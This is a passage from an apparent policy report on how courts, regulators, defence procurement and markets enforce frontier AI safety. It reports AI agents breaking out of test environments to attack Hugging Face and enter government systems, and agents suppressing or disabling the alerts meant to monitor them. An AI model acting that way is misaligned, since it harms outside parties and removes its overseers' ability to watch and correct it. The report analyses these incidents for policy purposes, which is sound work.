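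| Court orders | None in its penalty clause | An order to stop or change the practice | An order to remove the danger |
| Money gained from the conduct | No | Repayment, and surrender of profits | No |

SB 53 is poorly suited to a case over the Hugging Face attack. It does not directly require developers to test their models in a secure environment, so the state would have to identify a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company had broken, then argue about its wording, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack may not have been a reportable incident under SB 53 either, because it injured nobody and happened during an evaluation. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge unsafe testing as unfair, whatever the framework promised. The state can also challenge a safety statement that was likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive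 anyone.

The biggest difference is what a judge can order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A company can treat a $1 million penalty as a cost of doing business, but it risks further penalties and contempt of court if it ignores an injunction. An injunction can also cost much more than a fine if it delays a release.

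The penalties themselves could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both OpenAI entities that the state has named, the maximum would be $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Misleading statements can produce many more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted each piece of marketing as a violation, for a total of about 240,000. If a court found that 100,000 Californians had each received a misleading safety statement from OpenAI, and counted each instance as a violation, the maximum penalty against one defendant would be $250 million.

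Surrendering profits may be less of a threat than it sounds, because the state would have to show how much OpenAI earned from the conduct it challenges. A company that misleads people about a product earns money from selling it, but the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face generated no direct sales. The state could argue that cheap, poorly monitored testing helped OpenAI release models sooner, but it would then have to separate the profit due to unsafe testing from the rest of OpenAI's profit.

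The nuisance claim treats OpenAI's testing like a polluting factory or an unsafe building. California argues that the danger to people who use computer networks outweighs whatever social value unsafe testing has. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice's announcement of the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI can reply that it has already removed the danger by strengthening its safeguards, but the state will answer that the incidents continued after July.

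California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before, but the process has been slow. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000, other local governments joined, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A frontier model can be obsolete within a year, so even a case that took a quarter as long would end after OpenAI had retired the models and probably the test environment.

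Unlike SB 53, general law also lets people other than the attorney general sue. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Their examples include a false tip to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect the civil penalties, and since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. Advocacy groups can sometimes meet this test by showing they had to divert staff and resources to deal with the conduct. A court is much less likely to stop the whole industry than to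 order one company to secure its tests.

Other states have used similar laws to sue over ChatGPT's effects on users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive trade practices, nuisance, negligence and product liability. It asked for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). By November, at least eight states were suing over alleged harm from the chatbot.

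The disadvantage of general law is that it doesn't specify in advance how secure a developer's test must be. A judge decides what was unfair only once the attack is known. An injunction would also bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could keep using the testing methods the court had forbidden, at least until someone sued them too.

### Europe's enforcement ladder

The European Commission has a more orderly set of powers under the AI Act, and each has its own condition:

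| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition | Use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It needs them to assess compliance | August, with further questions in November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | The answers are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | None announced |
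| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply or reduce a risk | To order risk reduction, it needs serious concerns from an evaluation | None announced |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, after the developer has had a chance to respond | None announced |

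The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. For example, it can fine a developer just for refusing access for an evaluation. It can also open a "structured dialogue" before ordering a corrective measure. If the developer then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This would let a reluctant developer settle without admitting a breach, and the Commission could fine the developer if it broke those commitments.

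By late November the Commission had used only the first step. Uuk describes an open letter urging EU leaders to use all the steps. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it. They also warned that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

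California moved faster than the European Commission, but it needs a judge to order changes. It went from a subpoena to a lawsuit in less than seven weeks, while the Commission waited more than ten weeks after its first requests and then sent more questions. The comparison is a little unfair, because a lawsuit is only an accusation, while the Commission would need evidence for a decision that could survive in court. European penalties can also take years. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. At that pace, a case against a frontier developer that began in December 2026 would end in late 2028.

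### The federal inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has its own inquiry into the AI industry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks.

The FTC has no frontier AI statute to enforce, so it relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, much like California's. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, so it seeks an order and penalises the company if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An FTC case against an AI developer would probably start the same way, with promises about testing and monitoring that the developer could later be fined for breaking.

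A federal case could also support the White House's argument that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government, since the FTC proposed in July that federal rules override conflicting state ones. But the inquiry may not lead to a case, and no public information about it shows which practices the FTC considers unlawful.

### What holds regulators back

Every regulator in this field has few people compared with the companies it oversees. California's complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and the European AI Office's safety team is also small. Lawyers can prove that a company missed a deadline, but the state will need experts on how agents escape test environments to prove that one was unsafe. Many of those experts work for AI companies or for evaluators that depend on the companies for access.

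Much of the evidence also comes from the accused company. Bonta relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its early October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. According to the Associated Press, he also argued that OpenAI's lack of transparency had left the true extent of its violations unknown. A lawsuit can help uncover that information, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

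The figure of 80 incidents shows how contested wording affects a case. The word "control" could cover both an agent that opened a forbidden website and one that attacked a hospital. If OpenAI counted broadly, its total may look worse than that of a competitor that used a narrower definition but whose agents misbehaved just as often. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not answered the state's "detailed questions" about the incidents, so California can't yet determine how broadly the company counted.

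The federal government opposes state enforcement in particular, but Bonta's reliance on general law may help him, because a consumer protection statute that also covers car dealers and toy makers is harder to portray as an attack on AI. Congress could still write a pre-emption law broad enough to cover such claims. The Commission also has reason to expect American retaliation if it fines an American company. Weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department denied visas to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

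California has a financial reason to be careful. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. A company that contributes so much to the state's finances can threaten to leave, which is presumably why Bonta asked OpenAI in 2025 to promise to stay. This dependence did not prevent him from suing, but it may have more influence on a settlement, where the public can't easily see what the state gave up.

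### The case for a gentle start

A regulator has good reasons to begin with questions and warnings when a law is new. Developers and officials are still working out what phrases such as "serious incident" mean, and a company that made an honest mistake may correct it once someone explains the rule. A warning can be enough when the duty is simple and the company already has the data. In clinical trials, for example, sponsors usually submitted missing results after an informal notice from the FDA.

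Harsh early enforcement could also make developers less candid. Suppose one developer searches its logs thoroughly and tells the state about 80 incidents, while another barely looks and reports five. If only the first is sued, every developer's lawyers will see a reason to look less closely. A regulator could reduce this risk by promising smaller penalties for incidents that companies find and report themselves, and larger ones for incidents that outsiders discover.

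Patience is harder to justify when outsiders bear the risk. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and neither did the Australian government agencies whose systems OpenAI's agents entered. If a warning fails to get a company to file an overdue form, no harm is done, but if it fails to prevent another agent from escaping, that agent could damage a hospital's network. Delay also lets doubtful practices become normal, which makes them harder to challenge.

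Officials had also tried gentler measures before November. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop risky tests, Bonta negotiated safety commitments with it, and his office subpoenaed it before suing. If the state's account of OpenAI's replies is accurate, this looks like the escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. If OpenAI was cooperating and needed more time, other companies could conclude from a lawsuit after seven weeks that cooperation gains them little.

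Questions and deadlines seem a sensible response to a vague system card. If a developer loses control of agents that can attack other people's computers, quicker action is needed, and a court order to secure testing would do more good than an early fine.

### How other companies respond to a penalty

No regulator has yet announced a fine under a frontier AI law, so the best evidence on how fining one company affects others comes from pollution regulation. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), by the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, uses monthly records from 1988 to 1996 for about 200 large American pulp and paper mills. It compares how often mills exceeded their water pollution limits after regulators had fined a mill in the same state with how often they did so when regulators had not.

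An additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined, which responded almost as strongly as the one that had. Shimshack and Ward attributed this to the regulator's reputation, since a fine showed every mill in the state that the regulator was willing to use its powers. They detected no effect from sanctions that didn't involve money.

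These results may overstate the effect somewhat. Regulators don't choose whom to fine at random, and some may fine a mill after an unusually bad year, when its pollution would have fallen anyway. The mills also reported their own discharges, so a fine might have changed the reports as well as the pollution.

Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan asked managers directly in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), a survey of 233 American firms. They wanted to know whether managers had heard of a severe penalty against another company in their industry, and whether it had changed what they did:

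- 42% could identify the particular severe case the researchers had in mind.
- 89% could recall some enforcement action against another firm.
- 63% said that they had taken some action on compliance after learning of such cases.

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan concluded that most of these firms were already complying for other reasons. News of a penalty reassured them that cheats got caught and reminded them to check their own procedures, but usually didn't make them more afraid. This is compatible with the large effect at the paper mills, because many violations come from worn equipment or careless operation. A manager who never planned to break the law could still prevent several violations by ordering an extra inspection after reading about a fine. Managers may also remember acting more responsibly than they did.

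A handful of AI developers could respond differently. They will certainly hear about any penalty, since they follow each other closely and the press covers every case, so the patchy knowledge found in the survey doesn't apply to them. They also have reason to think they could face a case like OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google have had incidents of their own, Bonta has said he is examining Anthropic, and the advocacy groups have sued five developers at once.

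A paper mill knows its pollution limit as a number and can install better equipment to stay below it. It's harder to tell what an AI developer would do to avoid being in OpenAI's position. It could build more secure test environments, which would lower its legal risk and make people safer. It could also lower its legal risk without making anyone safer, by making fewer public promises about those environments, keeping fewer records or defining "loss of control" more narrowly.

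Large developers can also respond by trying to change the law. A single paper mill had little hope of persuading Congress to remove its state regulator's powers, but six AI companies whose leaders meet the president have a better chance. A costly judgment in California would give them more reason to seek a federal law that overrides state claims, so a first penalty could increase spending on both safety and lobbying.

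There are too few companies to repeat Shimshack and Ward's analysis, but researchers could track incident reports after the lawsuit. If developers report fewer incidents and outside security researchers also find fewer, the tests have probably become safer. If only the developers' count falls, they have more likely learned to disclose less.

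## Safety requirements in defence contracts and in commercial markets

A large customer that threatens to buy elsewhere can make a company change much sooner than a lawsuit can. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The department has spent a decade trying to make those companies protect sensitive data, often against their objections. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic from its contracts because the company would not drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. A powerful customer can therefore push an AI developer to be either more or less cautious.

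### From solicitation to payment

The department's cybersecurity rules show how a procurement condition works. Before inviting bids, programme officials choose a security level based on how sensitive the contract's data will be. A contracting officer writes that level into the solicitation, the document that invites bids, and a bidder must have reached it by the time the department awards the contract. The condition can also apply when the department decides whether to extend a contract, according to Akin Gump's *DoD Begins Phased Implementation of CMMC Final Rule*. The winner and any subcontractors that handle the same data must confirm every year that they still comply. Each invoice is a claim for money under a contract that includes the security requirement, which matters if the company has lied about its security.

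Unlike a regulator, a buyer can switch suppliers without proving a violation in court, and it can pay for compliance by accepting a higher price. In the deterrence formula, a lost contract is one of the other losses (L), and the buyer can impose it almost with certainty. If a supplier makes $1 million a year from a contract that requires a $200,000 certificate, it will get the certificate. A machine shop that makes $50,000 a year from defence work would need four years to recover the same cost, and might stop selling to the military instead.

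But the buyer also needs the product. If only one company makes a submarine part and that company fails its security assessment, the department must either waive the rule or go without the part. Department leaders can grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the cybersecurity programme.

### Self-assessed cybersecurity

The department's main standard is NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It protects "controlled unclassified information", such as engineering drawings that are not secret but could help an adversary. Contractors that handled this information had to implement the standard by 31 December 2017. They promised to do so by accepting their contracts, and usually nobody checked. They could also claim to have implemented the standard if they had written plans for adding any missing protections.

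GAO traces the later reforms to a 2019 report by the department's inspector general, who found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The failures included weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

In November 2020 the department began requiring contractors to report a score. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how important the requirement is. A company that meets 80 requirements and misses ten of each value would score 20:

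110 − (10 × 1) − (10 × 3) − (10 × 5) = 20

The lowest possible score is −203. The rule set no passing score, so a company that scored poorly could still win a contract, much as a New York employer could publish a poor bias audit and still comply. Merrill Research surveyed 300 contractors in 2022 and found that 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the survey, but contractors had little reason to understate their scores.

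### Penalties for false claims

A contractor that overstates its security can be liable under the US False Claims Act if it knew that a claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Failing to check a form before signing it is therefore a poor defence. The contractor can owe three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

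MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case, one of several that the Justice Department has announced:

| Contractor | Year of settlement | What the government alleged | Sum | Whistleblowers' share |
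|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | It misrepresented its security in contracts with the military and NASA | $9 million | $2.61 million |
| Penn State University | 2024 | It failed to meet security requirements in 15 contracts | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | It reported a false score and left it uncorrected | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | Raytheon used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 contracts | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
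| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | A laboratory lacked antivirus software, and the reported score did not describe a real system | $875,000 | $201,250 |

Insiders started all five cases, which suggests that the department's own checks were missing violations, although a settlement does not prove that the contractor broke the law. The state frontier AI laws offer whistleblowers no such reward. An employee who knows that an AI developer invented a test result therefore has a stronger financial reason to report it if the developer used the result to win a federal contract.

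The settlements were small for the largest contractors. Raytheon's parent company had sales of about $80 billion in 2024, so the $8.4 million settlement was about 0.01% of that. A $4.6 million payment would be a much heavier burden for a smaller company like MORSECORP.

Waivers can also weaken the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a false statement violates the Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If officials know about a violation and pay anyway, their payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Therefore, a department that regularly overlooks poor security because it needs the product gives contractors a defence.

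### Outside assessors and the 2026 suspension

The US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were meeting the standards they had already agreed to. Industry objected that it was too complex and expensive, especially for the small businesses that make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. The department simplified it in 2021, cutting the number of levels from five to three.

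At Level 1, companies with less sensitive contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and companies that handle defence-related controlled information must hire an approved outside assessor every three years. They need at least 88 points and have 180 days to fix most remaining gaps. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government staff assess the companies.

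The department planned to introduce these checks in four phases. Phase 1, which required only self-assessments in most cases, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have made outside assessments a general condition of Level 2 contracts a year later. Phase 3 would have brought in Level 3 in 2027, and Phase 4 would have applied the whole system from 2028.

There were too few assessors for this timetable. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that 76,598 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment. GAO reported that the programme had 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025. With a new assessment every three years, each firm would have had to assess about 278 companies a year, more than one every working day:

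76,598 ÷ 92 ÷ 3 ≈ 278

Another 28 firms were going through the approval process, but adding all of them would have lowered the figure only to about 213. GAO found that the department had not worked out what to do if the assessors could not keep up. The department's own staff were also unprepared. The programme office's training goal required about 113,000 employees to take an introductory online course, but only 267 had completed it by September 2025.

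On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 for a 60-day review. Officials gave the shortage of assessors as one reason, according to SecurityWeek. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that they also argued the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. On 3 September, before the review ended, the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts.

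In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. When it suspended Phase 2, it cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needed an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself (MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). The Small Business Administration's figures probably include the cost of becoming secure as well as the cost of the assessment. If the two groups of businesses are otherwise similar, removing the outside assessor would leave about two-thirds of the cost.

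Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to the review favoured pausing the programme and reforming it to some degree. She argued that compliance "doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows a company's condition only on the day it is done. This is true, but a self-assessment has the same weakness and is easier to falsify. She also complained that CMMC did not explain how to protect a factory's production line, which is a better reason to change the requirements.

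The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that self-assessment had already failed and that nothing could replace third-party verification. Its role depends on outside assessments, but the inspector general had reached a similar conclusion about contractors' security in 2019. The SBA Office of Advocacy notes that the department nevertheless asked companies how it could better use self-attestation.

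The department did accept some private checks. In September it directed officials to accept certificates from independent accounting firms in place of some government reviews of contractors' business systems, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting*. It seems to have objected mainly to checks that slowed purchases or discouraged new suppliers.

By late October the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). On 18 November small contractors told a House subcommittee that the government often marked too much information as sensitive. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any fixes needed to pass. According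 to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he wanted the government to mark information more precisely so that fewer companies would have to meet the standard, but he did not want the standard lowered.

### What the outside checks changed

The department suspended outside assessments before they became a general condition of its contracts, so there is no good measure of whether they reduced theft of military data. Their clearest effect was on costs. Under self-assessment, a company could avoid much of the expense of meeting the 2017 standard by overstating its security. Outside assessors would have made that harder, so some of the cost companies attributed to CMMC was probably for security they had already promised.

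Companies also prepared because they might be checked. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that assesses contractors. About 78% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, while 22% had delayed or slowed their efforts. The true share that continued could be lower, because Redspin benefits from demand for certificates and companies interested in them may have been more likely to answer.

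Some large contractors continued to demand certificates from their suppliers. Only 23% of those surveyed said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors, and another 40% were still deciding. A requirement can therefore remain in use after the government suspends it, at least for a while, if private customers have reasons to keep it.

The department still requires the underlying security measures, and Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* warns contractors not to stop work on them. The government will rely on self-assessments and selected inspections by its own staff. Companies must sign statements that they comply, and NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a guide for defence suppliers in North Carolina, notes that the accuracy of these statements now matters more. The Justice Department can still bring False Claims Act cases, so contractors face a small chance of a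 large penalty instead of a check every three years.

### How the Pentagon tests AI

Most of the department's rules on testing AI apply to its own officials, who decide whether a system is good enough to use. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review certain kinds before the military develops or fields them. People must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports. The department has published guidance on testing other AI systems, but this guidance binds a supplier only if an official writes it into a contract.

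These tests also have a different purpose from those in the frontier AI laws. Military testers mainly check whether a system works on its mission, including when an enemy tries to confuse it, while California's law deals with whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model could summarise intelligence reports very accurately and still give dangerous help to someone making a pathogen. The military may also keep its results secret, so the public could learn little from them.

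In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 to 46. The office independently judges how weapons perform in realistic tests. Hegseth said it duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but they have more reason to be lenient than the office does because they want their programmes to succeed.

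Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It treated slow testing and certification as obstacles to remove, and let officials waive internal requirements that weren't set by statute. Even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months, so an independent audit would rarely fit within 30 days unless it began before release.

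By contrast, Congress used the defence policy act of December 2025 to tell the department to create a team to develop common methods for assessing AI models. It also ordered security requirements for AI suppliers. These requirements could build on existing programmes such as CMMC. Seven months later the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments, so it may have to find another way to check AI suppliers.

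### The dispute with Anthropic

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of War in July 2025. In January 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

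Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out was illegal, or to develop weapons that operated without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The two sides disagreed less about the department's stated plans than about who should decide the limits. If the department later changed its plans, or lawyers took a broader view of what was legal, Anthropic's terms would still apply but the department's assurance might not.

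On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. Sam Altman said it respected similar limits, but OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results:

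| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the department punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because negotiations had failed |
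| Result | A permanent injunction against the broader ban | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The district judge, Rita Lin, had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she noted that the government had banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. She called the record of the government's evidence "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)).

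The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the majority accepted two pieces of evidence that Claude might be unreliable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found the department's fear of losing lives reasonable, whatever Anthropic's intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because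 she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

The case for the government is that elected leaders should decide how to fight a war, and soldiers need to know that their software will work. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier means no harm. The think tank says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal.

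Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer respond in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that this reasoning could apply to almost any supplier. They ask whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. They also note that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery.

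The department had a strong case for ending its own contract, because a buyer does not have to accept terms it dislikes. Preventing other contractors from using Claude in military work is harder to justify but has some connection to the department's concern about reliability. The ban on all business with Anthropic, which the California court struck down, had much less to do with that concern.

Both sides also relied on the claim that Claude was not fully dependable. Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had suggested at the hearing in May that unpredictability was itself a reason to worry (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). A developer that publishes frank test results could therefore give a dissatisfied buyer a reason to exclude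 it. State law may offer little protection, since California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But the department had already asked some of them to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. If such a certification were false, the government could use the False Claims Act, the law behind the cybersecurity settlements, to enforce a ban that arose from a supplier's safety limits.

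On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

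Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares rose 17% on the first day. Anthropic was able to refuse the department because it had many other customers. A supplier that depended on the military for most of its income would have found refusing much harder.

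### The cost of releasing second

Commercial competition can discourage testing even when nobody asks a developer to be less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

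Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its result is 0.4. B can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.1, for a result of 0.5, but the chance of disaster is then 90%. To stay ahead, A has to reduce its safety level to below 0.4. If a law required both teams to choose at least 0.8, A could still win with a result of 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be no more than 20%.

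This helps explain why a leading developer might welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which exaggerates the pressure. In practice, several companies release new AI models every few months, and a developer that comes second this month can come first next time. But with releases this frequent, developers are repeatedly tempted to shorten their tests.

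Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that the company may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Such a clause might keep a careful developer from losing customers to a careless one without making anyone safer, but it could also allow one careless release to lower the standard at several companies.

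### Customers, insurers and investors

Business customers can make testing profitable. A bank that wants to use AI for customer service will ask whether the model leaks data or gives wrong answers, and often wants an independent accountant's report on the supplier's security controls. Developers also seek certificates to reassure such customers. In January 2025 Anthropic announced its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

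But customers mostly pay to prevent harm to themselves. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, nearly all the victims will be people who never bought it. Economists call such harm to people outside a transaction an externality. If the bank paid for better pathogen testing, everyone else would benefit too, including competitors who paid nothing. Market demand is therefore likely to produce good tests for data leaks and reliability, but too few for catastrophic risks.

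Insurers could in theory correct some of this by charging careless developers more. Better testing would then lower a developer's premiums, much as a voluntary audit under California's SB 813 could lower the expected cost of a lawsuit.

AI is difficult to insure because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay for about ten losses a year, or $10 million. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

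In 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Exclusions give business customers a reason to be careful, since they would bear any loss themselves, but they also mean that no insurer will inspect the AI supplier on their behalf. A few new companies offer specialist cover that depends on passing tests, although an insurer is unlikely to pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

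A company with shares on an American exchange must also tell investors about its important risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they did not. An AI developer that publicly exaggerated its safety testing could face a similar case if the claim mattered to investors.

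Listed companies must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Some incidents could therefore be disclosed sooner than under California's 15-day deadline. But investors care about the effect on the company, so a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might not have to report that an AI agent had escaped from a test and briefly entered a stranger's computer. Listing gives a developer another reason to avoid precise safety promises, because shareholders as well as regulators could sue over them.

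### Law, contract and market compared

These pressures can reinforce each other. A false statement in a system card could lead to a penalty in California, a shareholder lawsuit and the loss of a government contract. The pressures can also conflict, as when Anthropic kept restrictions that its military customer wanted it to drop.

| | Law | Defence contract | Commercial market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Legislators and regulators, after lobbying by developers | The department, within limits set by Congress | Customers, insurers and investors, each for their own purposes |
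| Who checks | Regulators, auditors, whistleblowers and outside critics | The department, outside assessors or the contractor itself | Customers' own staff, hired auditors and financial analysts |
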